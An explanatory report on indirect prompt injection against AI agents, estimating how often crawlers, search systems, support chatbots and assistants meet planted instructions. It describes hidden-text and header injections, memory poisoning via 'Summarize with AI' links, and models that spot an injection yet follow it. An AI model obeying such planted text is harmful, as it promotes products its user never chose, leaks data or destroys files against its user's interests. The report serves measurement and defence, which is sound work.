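# Which AI Agents Are Targeted by Prompt Injection, and Why

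## How planted instructions reach an agent, and what counts as being targeted

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the system follows them instead of its user. It matters most for AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that read outside content and can take actions or make decisions with it. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues added "indirect" in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) for cases where a stranger, not the user, supplies the text. They also made the attack work against the Bing chat assistant of the time.

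Suppose a person asks an AI assistant to pick the best apartment listing for a given budget and neighbourhood. One landlord has added a line to a listing that tells any AI reader to choose that apartment, whatever the client wants. The assistant reads this line when it opens the listing to check the rent and floor area. If it follows the instruction, the person ends up with a worse apartment and probably never learns why. The example comes from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), which compares the technique to phishing, with the AI in place of the person who falls for the email.

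An agent can mistake planted text for an instruction because its language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) contrasts this with databases. Attackers also slip commands into database queries, but a programmer can stop them by passing outside text separately, in a form the database never executes. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can train a model to give fetched text less authority, or mark where that text begins and ends. Both measures help, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the fetched text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the flaw may never be completely fixed.

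In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, usually to get around the developer's rules. Indirect injection requires no access to the system, because the attacker only has to put text somewhere the system will read it. Indirect injection also seems harder to defend against at present. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, of about 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones. The two tests use different tasks, so the direction of the gap is more informative than its size.

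### Four steps from placing to harm

An indirect prompt injection (from here on, just "injection") does damage only after four steps: someone places the text, an agent reads it, the agent obeys it, and the resulting action has an effect. An agent that ranks high on one step may rank very low on the next.

Placing an injection is the easiest step to observe, because anyone can scan the public web. It is also the furthest from harm. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found about half of its confirmed injections in HTTP headers, the technical information a web server sends before the page. An agent whose software gives the model only the page's text never reads them. Sometimes nobody knows how far an injection got. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement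 with hidden text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a reviewer in actual use.

An agent can read far more injections than it obeys. In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an email agent a file of secrets and fifteen lines of security instructions, then posted its address on the forum Hacker News as a challenge. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. By June there had been 6,000 attempts, according to Willison (2026), and nobody had extracted the secret. Few agents can have had a higher exposure, which is the number of injections an agent reads in a given period, whether or not it obeys them. Its compliance rate, the share of injections read that the agent follows, was zero for attempts to extract the secret.

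None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If they were independent draws from a single population, a true success rate above about 0.05% would be unlikely. But most of the attacks Irarrázaval saw involved no back-and-forth with the agent, the agent had recorded in its memory that the volume looked like a security exercise, and after a few hundred attacks it began skipping messages. It also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training against injections is working, but still advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

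A model can also notice an injection and still follow it. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which models summarised web pages containing injections, and in six of them the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

The last step depends on the agent's privileges, meaning what it can do or see, such as sending email, making payments, running commands or reading private files. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in a LinkedIn profile asking AI recruiters to include a flan recipe in their messages, and NDTV reported that a recruiter's message arrived with the recipe in it. That injection completed all four steps, but its only effect was an unwanted recipe in a message. An agent with access to a bank account could do much more harm by following a planted instruction in the same way. David C puts the worst case at whatever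 an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Safeguards outside the model can still stop the attack at this step. OpenAI's agent, for instance, asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase, so an attentive user can decline.

### Three grades of aim

Injections differ in how narrowly their authors aim them. An indiscriminate injection is meant for any AI system that reads it. In 2026, Google scanned an archive of the public web and found a site whose author had hidden an instruction telling any AI that read it to change its conversational tone, apparently as a prank.

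A class-aimed injection is meant for one kind of agent, such as hiring screeners or coding agents, without a particular victim in mind. Mattis's flan request is an example. Its wording addressed language models in general, but it was in a LinkedIn profile, and recruiting software is almost the only software that reads a profile and then messages its owner. Analysts often have to infer the target from where the text appears and what it would make an agent do, and they will sometimes be wrong.

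A single-victim injection goes to a chosen person, organisation or deployment. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes one in which an attacker emails an instruction to somebody whose Copilot assistant manages their inbox, and the assistant reads it and sends private data out. Security researchers at Cato AI Labs demonstrated the attack. Microsoft has fixed the flaws, and the researchers found no sign of anyone using them outside research tests or demonstrations.

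"Targeted" can mean that an agent encounters injections or that an attacker singled it out. A crawler that reads a billion pages may take in thousands of injections written by people who never thought about its operator. A finance director's email assistant might read just one, which somebody spent a week writing for it. Whether that week of work was worthwhile depends on the time and money the attack took and what the attacker gained.

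"Attacker" is a loose term for the people who place these texts, since some are site owners trying to turn scrapers away or expose bots that fill in their forms. Unit 42's article opens by telling AI agents not to follow the commands the article discusses or extract text from its images. If a user had asked an agent to transcribe those images, this well-meant instruction would have diverted the agent from that request, which is close to the definition of an injection.

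### Working out exposure

An agent's exposure depends on how much it reads and on how much of that material carries an injection. Since the second quantity varies between web pages, emails and documents, the calculation goes channel by channel:

expected injections read = the sum, over all channels, of (items read × share of items carrying an injection)

Every figure in the following example is invented. An office assistant reads 1,000 web pages, 200 emails and 50 shared documents a week. One web page in 10,000 carries an injection, one email in 1,000 and one document in 500. The web contributes 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 injections a week, email 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, and documents 50 × 0.002 = 0.1. The total is 0.4 a week, or about 21 a year. Email supplies half of it from a sixth of the reading. (The invented share for web pages is generous: the one Khodayari and colleagues measured works out at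 about eight in a million.)

Often the more useful question is how likely the agent is to meet at least one injection. If a share p of items carry one, and the agent reads n items drawn independently, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that a single item is clean is (1 − p), so the chance that all n items are clean is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of meeting at least one injection is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the assistant's 1,000 weekly web pages, this is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. After ten weeks and 10,000 pages, it is about 63%. The expected number of injections by then is one, but some runs of 10,000 pages contain two or three and others contain none. With several channels, the chance of staying clean in all of them is the product of the chances for each. Subtracting that product from 1 gives this assistant about a 33% chance of meeting an injection in any one week.

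The word "independently" matters there because injections cluster. In the web archive that Khodayari and colleagues used to estimate prevalence, the 9,676 pages with injections came from only 285 hosts. A host is one web server name and may carry many pages. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one host in 10,000 has an injection on every page, the rest have none, and the agent reads 1,000 pages from a single host. The expected number of injections is still 0.1, but the chance of meeting at least one falls from 9.5% to 0.01%.

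### Why the published rates do not line up

Published figures on injections range from zero to almost 80%. They usually can't be ranked because they have different denominators and the information needed to convert one into another is missing.

*Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* (Touil, 2026) reports that Microsoft's security product Defender caught almost 10,000 attempts in that time. Without the total volume of mail, this figure can't be turned into a rate. It counts injections placed in emails, not ones an assistant read. Defender now quarantines these messages, so an assistant should never read the ones it catches, and exposure depends on the ones it misses.

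Whether to count web pages or hosts depends on who wrote the injections. Khodayari and colleagues point out that an operator can put an injection on thousands of pages with a single server setting, so the host is the sensible unit in that case. On a job board, each advertisement may have its own author, and counting hosts would reduce hundreds of separate decisions to plant an injection to one.

Surveys count organisations, so a firm with one agent counts as much as a firm with a thousand. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports that one organisation in five has had a breach related to an AI agent. An incident is a wider category than a breach,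 and neither has to involve an injection. Zenity, which commissioned the first survey, and NeuralTrust, which ran the second, both sell security for AI agents.

Laboratory studies count attempts and assume that the agent has already read the injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which real attackers seldom can. On the other hand, an attempt succeeded only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and concealed it, so the success rate excludes cases where the agent obeyed openly.

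An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a success rate against that model of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. The Decoder reports a rate of zero for the same model on a different test with 129 browser scenarios. The formula above cannot convert a single-attempt rate into a rate for many attempts. VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of first attempts succeeded against an older model, Opus 4.6, in a test where it operated a graphical interface without added safeguards. If attempts were independent, the cumulative rate would pass 98% by the twentieth. The measured rate was 78.6% after two hundred, presumably because every attempt failed in some scenarios while early attempts succeeded in others.

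In principle, multiplying an agent's exposure to injections by its compliance rate gives the number it obeys. A hypothetical assistant that reads 0.4 injections a week and follows 2% of them would obey one about every 125 weeks. But both figures must describe the same injections, and few published pairs do. A compliance rate from a contest would not apply if the injections an agent meets are much cruder than the contestants', and Google judged most of the injections it found on the web to be unsophisticated.

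Deployed agents fall roughly into six groups according to what they read and what they do with it. Web crawlers and AI search systems read the open web. Assistants that recommend products and sources read pages whose owners want the recommendation. Screening systems read applications, advertisements and papers whose authors want a favourable verdict. Email assistants read whatever anyone sends them. Web agents can buy things and act inside their users' accounts, and coding agents read issues, packages and documentation that strangers wrote.

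## Web crawlers and AI search: a count across 1.2 billion pages

Web crawlers and AI search systems read the open web in bulk, so an instruction on a public page is more likely to reach them than any other kind of agent. How often that happens depends first on how common injections are. Khodayari and colleagues made the most thorough count, searching about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a free monthly archive of public web pages. Their sample held 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts. The whole release held 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts, according to Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025).

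The team looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as those telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Many pages discuss prompt injection without attempting it, so they read the matches in page content and discarded the false ones. They accepted matches in HTTP headers automatically, presumably because hardly anyone writes about the subject there. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

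The researchers then searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines that index how internet servers respond to requests, including the response headers. This brought the collection to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The added injections help show what injections look like, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because the researchers searched for matching servers rather than checking a fixed set of pages. The host count changed the most, with all but 285 of the 2,042 hosts coming from Censys and Shodan.

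The rates therefore rest on the Common Crawl finds alone:

9,676 pages ÷ 1.2 billion pages = about 8 per million pages

285 hosts ÷ 24.8 million hosts = about 11 per million hosts

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, give a higher rate for the web, roughly 13 injections per million pages. They divided their whole collection of injections, including those found through Censys and Shodan, by the number of Common Crawl pages. Without the Censys and Shodan finds, the rate is about 10 injections per million pages. That is slightly higher than the share of pages with injections because some pages contain more than one.

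### How many injections an agent would read

An agent that reads 1,000 random pages a day would read 365,000 in a year. At 8 per million, about three of those pages would contain injections. If the pages were independent draws, the agent would have a 95% chance of reading at least one. Clustering can greatly lower that chance. If all the pages came from 5,000 randomly chosen hosts (an invented number), the chance that any of those hosts carried an injection would be about 6%.

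Even the estimate of three a year is too high for an agent that receives only the text in a page's ordinary elements, without the headers, comments and metadata. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in ordinary elements on 3,276 pages. Even if all of them came from Common Crawl, the agent would encounter only about one a year.

How often an agent encounters injections also depends on which sites it visits. Khodayari and colleagues compared injection rates across Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity. Rates were low among the top 10,000 sites and rose sharply beyond the 100,000th place. They were higher for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services, even among some popular sites, and comparatively low for banking and air travel. An agent that compares shop prices probably reads more injections per thousand pages than one that checks flight times.

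AI search systems mostly read popular sites. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compares the median Tranco rank of the sites that different engines cite, counting only sites in the top million. The median was 2,352 for ordinary search results, 1,124 for a GPT model with a search tool and 5,647 for Sonar, Perplexity's search model. All three medians are well inside the top 10,000, so a typical cited page is probably less likely to carry an injection than a random page.

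Most AI search engines use obscure sites more than ordinary search does. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews (the summaries Google shows above its results) and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model on 11,500 queries. The 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of sources in ordinary search, 36.5% in AI Overviews and 27.9% in Gemini. AI Overviews also drew on more distinct sites outside the top 100,000, where injection rates are higher, than ordinary search did. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) also reports that AI search engines other than ChatGPT use less popular sites more than ordinary search does.

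AI Overviews cited about nine sources per answer in the study by Grossman and colleagues. At the injection rate for random pages, a million answers would draw on about 75 pages with injections, though the service's preference for popular sites should lower that number. The operator's system would probably read injections every day, even though one user might go years without getting an affected answer.

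Bulk crawlers read the most pages. One that fetched the entire October 2025 release would collect about 21,000 pages with injections. But many crawlers don't use a language model. Common Crawl's software saved all 9,676 affected pages without incident, since it only stores what it fetches. The instructions can have an effect only later, if somebody runs a model over the stored text or trains one on it. This report therefore counts a scraper as an agent if it uses a model to pick out or summarise content, but doesn't count a plain crawler.

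Injections also tend to stay up, so a system that revisits its pages will read the same ones repeatedly. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among the pages with an archived copy from the relevant date, 93% already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures measure the age of the surviving injections, not how long a new one lasts, because a single snapshot is more likely to catch an injection that stays up for a year than one that stays up for a week.

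The team found faster turnover when it checked in the other direction. In January 2026, it reloaded pages that had injections in their HTML elements, and about a third of those injections were gone. Some had been in job or product listings that had since closed. Others may still have been on the page served to ordinary visitors, because a site can send an automated browser a different one.

### Who places them, and for which agents

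Site operators place most of these injections on their own pages. Khodayari and colleagues traced 78.4% of the injections they collected to a site's own content and 20.1% to content on someone else's platform. Only 1.4% came through user interactions, the route open to people without their own page.

Most of the injections reused the same wording. The researchers grouped injections that shared most of their words into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the collection. The most common template appeared 3,504 times. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at Forcepoint, a security company, noticed similar reuse in a separate search for injections and took it as a sign of organised tooling. Copying explains the reuse at least as well, because a site owner who sees an anti-AI header on someone else's server can add it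 to their own in a minute, and Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination.

Two researchers grouped the injections by meaning and labelled each group with its aims and the kinds of agent it seemed to address. One injection could have several aims, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts | Agents the wording seems to address |
|---|---|---|---|
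| Disrupting or degrading the system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Scrapers, search, customer support, task agents |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Scrapers, search |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Scrapers, search, task agents |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | All kinds |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Search, customer support, hiring |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Customer support, task agents |

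Nearly all the disruptive injections are instructions to produce random strings, endless repetition, or so much text that the model reaches its token limit. The data protection group covers copyright notices and requests not to reuse personal details. Most of the bot-exposing injections are instructions to include a telltale word in the output, which reveals that an AI filled in a form or wrote a forum post. A smaller number are instructions to contact a server that logs the visit. The reputation group promotes products and sources, mainly through AI search, and includes 48 injections that promote job candidates.

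Khodayari and colleagues conclude that crawlers and scrapers are the main targets, which fits the three largest identifiable aims. They can't give a percentage because their mapping shows which agents go with each aim, not how many injections target each agent. They also inferred the agents from their own reading of the text. Someone who hides a line telling any AI to print nonsense may have had in mind a training crawler, a chatbot, or nothing in particular. In practice, most of these injections are indiscriminate, and crawlers receive them because they read everything.

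### Customer-support agents

Support chatbots attract a different mix of attacks. Khodayari and colleagues name them as the main target of attempts to steal data and to run commands. Both are rare. The study found 13 injections aimed at data theft, nine of which asked only for the chatbot's own hidden instructions, and 157, from 24 hosts, that tried to issue commands such as deleting a database. The researchers single out support chatbots because these are often connected to customer records, internal software and payment systems, so one successful attack could do more harm than a thousand spoiled summaries.

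Those injections were on public web pages, but a shop's chatbot usually reads only the shop's own site. To reach it, an outsider has to get text published on that site, for example by posting a customer review. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examines 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made components that more than 10,000 websites use to add a chatbot. Fifteen of them could load a site's content into the chatbot, for instance by scraping its pages, and none of those fifteen separated the owner's text from text written by customers. About 13% of e-commerce sites had already exposed their chatbots to such third-party text.

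That makes the attack possible on many shops, but it doesn't show that anyone is trying it. If attackers were filling reviews with instructions for chatbots, user interactions should account for more than 1.4% of injections. The low share is only weak evidence against such attacks, because an archive might miss reviews that load only when a visitor scrolls to them.

*When AI Meets the Web* also reports that eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, failed to protect the conversation history as it travelled between the visitor's browser and the chatbot. A visitor could forge earlier messages, including ones that appear to come from the system, which is a form of direct injection. An attacker who can type to a support bot may have little reason to plant an injection in a review and wait for the bot to read it.

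### Is "do not copy this" an attack?

Much of the exposure described so far comes from people who want AI systems to leave their work alone. A notice telling AI systems not to train on a page fits the definition of an injection, but it is less obvious whether it is also an attack.

Nakibly and Babo, who work for the security company Radware and study injections on the code-hosting site GitHub, count text as an attack if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, regardless of who wrote it. They keep a separate defensive category for text that restricts agents, asks them to identify themselves or sets traps for them. Their definition alone doesn't show that a notice turning scrapers away is harmless, because a scraper's operator loses something when the scraper leaves. Calling the notice harmless also requires judging that the operator had no claim on the page.

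That judgement is easy for a plain refusal, where the agent's user loses only one page. It gets harder with more demanding instructions. Google found many sites that told AI systems not to crawl them, and one that lured them to a page of text that never finished loading, apparently to waste their resources. Unit 42 found a page that seemed intended to block data extraction. Whoever wrote it may have felt as entitled to do so as someone posting a copyright notice, but its commands would have deleted everything on the user's disk and crashed the machine if the agent had obeyed.

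Defence and disruption also overlap in the large count. Khodayari and colleagues classify instructions to produce garbage as offensive and notices about personal information as defensive. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,840 have the first and 1,501 have the second, so at least 1,299 have both. Many site owners evidently try to protect their pages by spoiling the output of anything that reads them. These instructions are poorly targeted, because they apply equally to a company collecting training data and an assistant summarising the page for someone who would otherwise have read it.

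Site owners have a gentler option in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit and what they may use. It seems to work when the company behind the crawler honours it. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that ordinary Google search often returned, and that all 21 block the Google crawler setting that governs Gemini's use of their pages. Robots.txt does not stop scrapers whose operators ignore it, and site owners who resort to injections presumably have those operators in mind.

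The motives behind injections don't change how often an agent encounters them, but they greatly affect the threat it faces. Injections that try to manipulate reputations, steal data or run commands appear on at most 12% of the affected pages in the full collection. If the same share holds in Common Crawl, an agent reading 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one about every three years.

### How often models obeyed

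Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct injections from the collection for their 5,200 summarising trials. They took one page for each injection and gave every page to 13 models in four formats. A person then read each output. The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

The format of the page made a large difference:

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Run failed |
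|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the HTML stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers' explanation is that HTML shows the model where an instruction came from. If a sentence is in a comment or a hidden element, the model can see that from the markup and treat the sentence as untrustworthy. Once the HTML is stripped, the sentence looks like part of the article.

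HTML and raw responses are also long, and they often exceeded a model's input limit. Those failed runs count as runs in which the model didn't obey, which makes the two formats look safer than they are. Leaving out the failures raises the rate of obedience for HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still far below the rate for plain text.

In some runs, the model may never have received the injection, which is harder to correct for. Converting a page to plain text discards its headers and comments, and a snapshot of the displayed page may omit hidden text. If some injections were lost this way, the plain-text figure understates how often models follow the injections they receive, and part of the snapshot's advantage comes from passing fewer injections to the model.

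Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, were the easiest to divert, following 4.2% of injections overall and 8.0% in plain text. Large open models followed 1.2%, while medium-sized and closed models each followed 0.6%. Size alone doesn't explain the order, since the medium group did better than the large one. The large group included Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, while the medium group was mostly newer. The gap between them is also only a few runs, with large models following injections in 14 of 1,200 runs and medium ones in 12 of 2,000.

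These results apply more to cheap scraping software than to the best agents now in use. The test included no Claude or Gemini models, and its newest OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, has since been superseded. The models had no tools and a single task, so the test measured whether an injection changed a summary. A complete agent might filter the page first, or might act on what it read.

A rough estimate from combining the two halves of the study is that an agent reading 1,000 random pages a day as plain text would meet about one injection a year. If it followed 3.9% of them, it would obey one about every 25 years, most likely by writing nonsense. The estimate could be well off in either direction, partly because the test gave every distinct injection equal weight, while a few of them appear thousands of times on the web.

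### Two other scans, and a disagreement about visibility

Google ran its own scan of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It searched for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each match belonged naturally in the page, and then had people review the results. It found a familiar mix of pranks, promotion, attempts to turn AI systems away, and a few attempts at theft or destruction. Google also described milder injections, in which site owners instruct AI summarizers to include useful context for readers. The attempts at theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

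The most quoted result is a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. The rise is hard to interpret because Google gave no count, and an increase from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, while one from 2,500 to 3,300 would be a clear trend. Archive growth doesn't explain the rise, because the February release was smaller. It held 2.1 billion pages according to Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), compared with 2.29 billion in November according to Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). If the 32% refers to raw numbers, the rise per page was about 44%.

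Unit 42 used telemetry from the security products of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. The company sells web filtering and protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but it also has data on pages that an archive may lack. The most common attacker intent was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 did not publish the total behind these percentages. One page contained 24 injection attempts, so if the percentages are shares of attempts, a handful of sites could change them substantially.

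Nonsense output is the most common aim in the counts by both Unit 42 and Khodayari and colleagues. Destructive instructions make up a much larger share of Unit 42's count than of the larger collection, where command attempts are only 1%. Unit 42 was searching for malicious pages, which probably raises its share. It also grades severity by what an instruction asks for, because it has little information on which ones succeed, so a one-line request to delete a database ranks as critical. Google looked at similar requests, thought them unlikely to work, and attributed most of them to individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

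The sources differ just as much on how many injections a human visitor could see. Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of the injections they found as invisible, while visible plain text was the most common method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. Headers explain part of the gap. About 70% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were in headers, comments and other places that browsers never display, and Unit 42 lists no header method among those it observed.

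Headers can't be the whole explanation, because most injections in ordinary page elements were hidden too. Of those that Khodayari and colleagues could still locate and check, 236 were visible and 2,703 were not. Their definition of hidden was broad. It included text whose contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1, a threshold from accessibility guidelines that a lot of legible pale grey text fails. They also counted text outside the visible part of the window, which may include ordinary footers that a visitor would reach by scrolling. Two of Unit 42's examples of visible injections were in footers, but footers account for almost none of the visible ones in the larger study. Much of the disagreement may come from whether small print at the bottom of a page counts as hidden.

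### What the counts leave out

The figure of 8 per million is a minimum. Khodayari and colleagues could find only injections that used one of their phrases, nearly all of which were in English. They would have missed a polite request in Portuguese, an instruction inside an image, new wording, or a page that a site shows only to certain agents. Nobody knows what fraction of injections the search caught, but if it was one in ten, the agent reading 1,000 random pages a day would meet about 30 a year instead of three.

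Nakibly and Babo tried a similar phrase search on GitHub and found mostly false positives. They matched 3,721 phrases against a month of posts and, after some filtering, had 123 candidates. They read these and rejected 116, many of which were posts by people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. Manual checking removes such false positives, and Khodayari and colleagues did check the matches in page content, but it can't find injections that the phrases missed. Nakibly and Babo switched to looking for hidden text of any wording, then checking whether it addressed an AI.

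Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawling, so it misses most social media. It probably also misses many of the sites whose owners object most strongly to scraping and have the best reason to plant a defensive injection.

Later counts cover other platforms and are hard to compare with this one. On GitHub, Nakibly and Babo found 16 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI per million issues, pull requests and comments up to September 2026. Two-thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and only 2% were attacks. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a paper by a master's student, reports far higher rates on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents: 18.85% of posts and comments in a first sample and 10.07% in a larger one. However, a single account skewed the first sample, and the published counts for that sample (4,209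 injections in 47,735 items) give 8.8%, not 18.85%. Moltbook is also a poor guide to the rest of the web because agents there write for other agents.

Google said in April that it would cover social media in a separate study, which doesn't seem to have appeared yet. Until it does, there is no comparable rate for sites such as LinkedIn, where an AI system read Mattis's request for a flan recipe.

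## Assistants that recommend products and sources

Many people now ask an AI assistant which product to buy or which website to trust, and businesses want to be recommended. Only about a tenth of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web tried to manipulate someone's reputation. The best-documented attempts to influence recommendations instead use a button on a company's own site, with a label such as "Summarize with AI". Microsoft (2026) found companies using these buttons to plant recommendations in their readers' assistants, and named the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

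### From a button to the assistant's memory

Most major assistants accept a request through a web address. When a reader clicks such a link, their own assistant opens with text from the link already in the input box. An ordinary summary button fills in only a request to summarize the page. Microsoft objects to buttons that add a second request, for example that the assistant remember the company that runs the site as a trusted source or recommend it first.

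The reader gets the summary. If the assistant also obeys the second request, it saves a note in its memory, which keeps facts and preferences between conversations. When the reader later asks for advice on the same subject, the assistant treats the note as the reader's own preference. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a company's finance chief clicks such a button on a blog post and forgets about it. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends that blog's cloud service, and the company signs a contract worth millions.

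A prompt prefilled by a link falls somewhere between direct and indirect injection. A stranger writes the text, but the user sends it, so the model receives it as the user's message. Training a model to give less authority to fetched text therefore doesn't help much. The assistant's developer has to filter out known attack wording, restrict what goes into memory, or warn the user before the request runs. The help page for *Share to AI*, a plugin that adds buttons with these links to WordPress sites, tells site owners that Claude may show a security banner when a link contains a prefilled prompt.

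Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found at least 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. Every prompt asked the assistant to remember something for later. The most aggressive ones included whole passages of marketing copy for it to save, and one promoted a security vendor.

These figures count different wordings, so they show that companies are placing the injections but give little indication of how many people were exposed. Microsoft doesn't report how many emails contained the links, how many people clicked, or how many assistants saved the note. Its count would also have missed any button whose link never appeared in an email. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* reports similar prompts on live marketing pages and on pages where a vendor compares itself with competitors,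 though most of the prefilled AI links were benign. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since Reflectiz is a security vendor and Microsoft sells both Copilot, one of the assistants the links target, and email security tools that can search for the links.

### Why memory attracts ordinary businesses

The second request depends on memory, because with it one click can influence the assistant's answers to every later question on the subject. Without memory, the request would achieve almost nothing, since the reader is already on the company's page and wants only a summary. A large user base helps too, because a line of text takes the same effort to write however many people click the button.

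Suppose 2,000 readers click a button, the assistant saves the note for one in ten of them, and each of those 200 asks five relevant questions a year. If the note changes the recommendation in one answer out of 50, the company gains 20 recommendations a year. (These figures are invented.) Twenty extra visits are worth almost nothing to a recipe site funded by advertising, but a firm selling $10,000 software contracts would profit from a single sale. Microsoft found both kinds of business using such buttons, presumably because they cost so little that even a small gain is worthwhile.

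Marketers promoted the method openly. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) presented it as a response to falling traffic from Google and compared it to building an email list. Yesilyurt suggested that shops run a campaign before Black Friday so that customers' assistants would already recognize the brand when the sales began. Yesilyurt also gave away a link generator and a WordPress plugin, and wrote that nobody was using the buttons yet. Less than eight months later, Microsoft published its list of 31 companies and traced the trend to ready-made tools, including a code package named after Yesilyurt's method.

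According to Microsoft, every case involved a real company rather than hackers or scammers. This is partly because Microsoft was searching for promotion. A fraudster could use the same method, and one of the prompts named a domain that is easily confused with a well-known website. But the buttons have spread among ordinary publishers. Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* says that hundreds of bloggers have tried them, though not all the buttons ask the assistant to remember anything.

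### Promotion planted on web pages

Other promoters put the instruction on a page and wait for an assistant to read it. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 1,521 reputation injections in their full collection into overlapping types.

| What the injection asks for | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion of content or a product | 1,040 | 1,006 | 35 |
| Citation of the page as a source | 542 | 541 | 2 |
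| Positive reviews | 502 | 431 | 85 |
| Links to a chosen site | 346 | 184 | 10 |
| Promotion of a job candidate | 48 | 40 | 23 |
| All reputation injections | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |

Product promotion is the most common type by number of injections, but requests for positive reviews appear on far more hosts, 85 of the 139. Nearly all the demands for citation come from one host that repeats the same text on 540 pages. More people have probably tried requesting positive reviews than any other type. Some of them may be academics rather than sellers, because academics have also hidden such requests in their papers.

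Unit 42 describes a page for a spa in Costa Rica with hidden text telling AI systems to write only praise and to explain why the spa is better than its competitors. It also found a site impersonating the betting brand 1win, with visible footer text describing it as the official site for India and the only trusted source. Unit 42 classes the 1win site as phishing and rates its injection as high severity and the spa's as medium. It gives no evidence that either injection changed an assistant's answer.

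Both injections are meant to get the assistant to make an undeserved recommendation. The harm depends on what happens to users who follow it. The spa's customer may still get a good massage, but the bettor could give a deposit or a password to criminals. The assistant can cause that loss without access to a bank account because the user makes the payment.

### Where search optimisation ends

Websites have adapted their text to search engines for decades. Doing the same for AI answers is called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Ordinary GEO makes a site's facts clearer or easier to find and leaves the assistant to judge them, whereas a site that uses prompt injection instructs the assistant what to conclude or do. This distinction is enough to classify most cases, and the search companies' rules roughly follow it.

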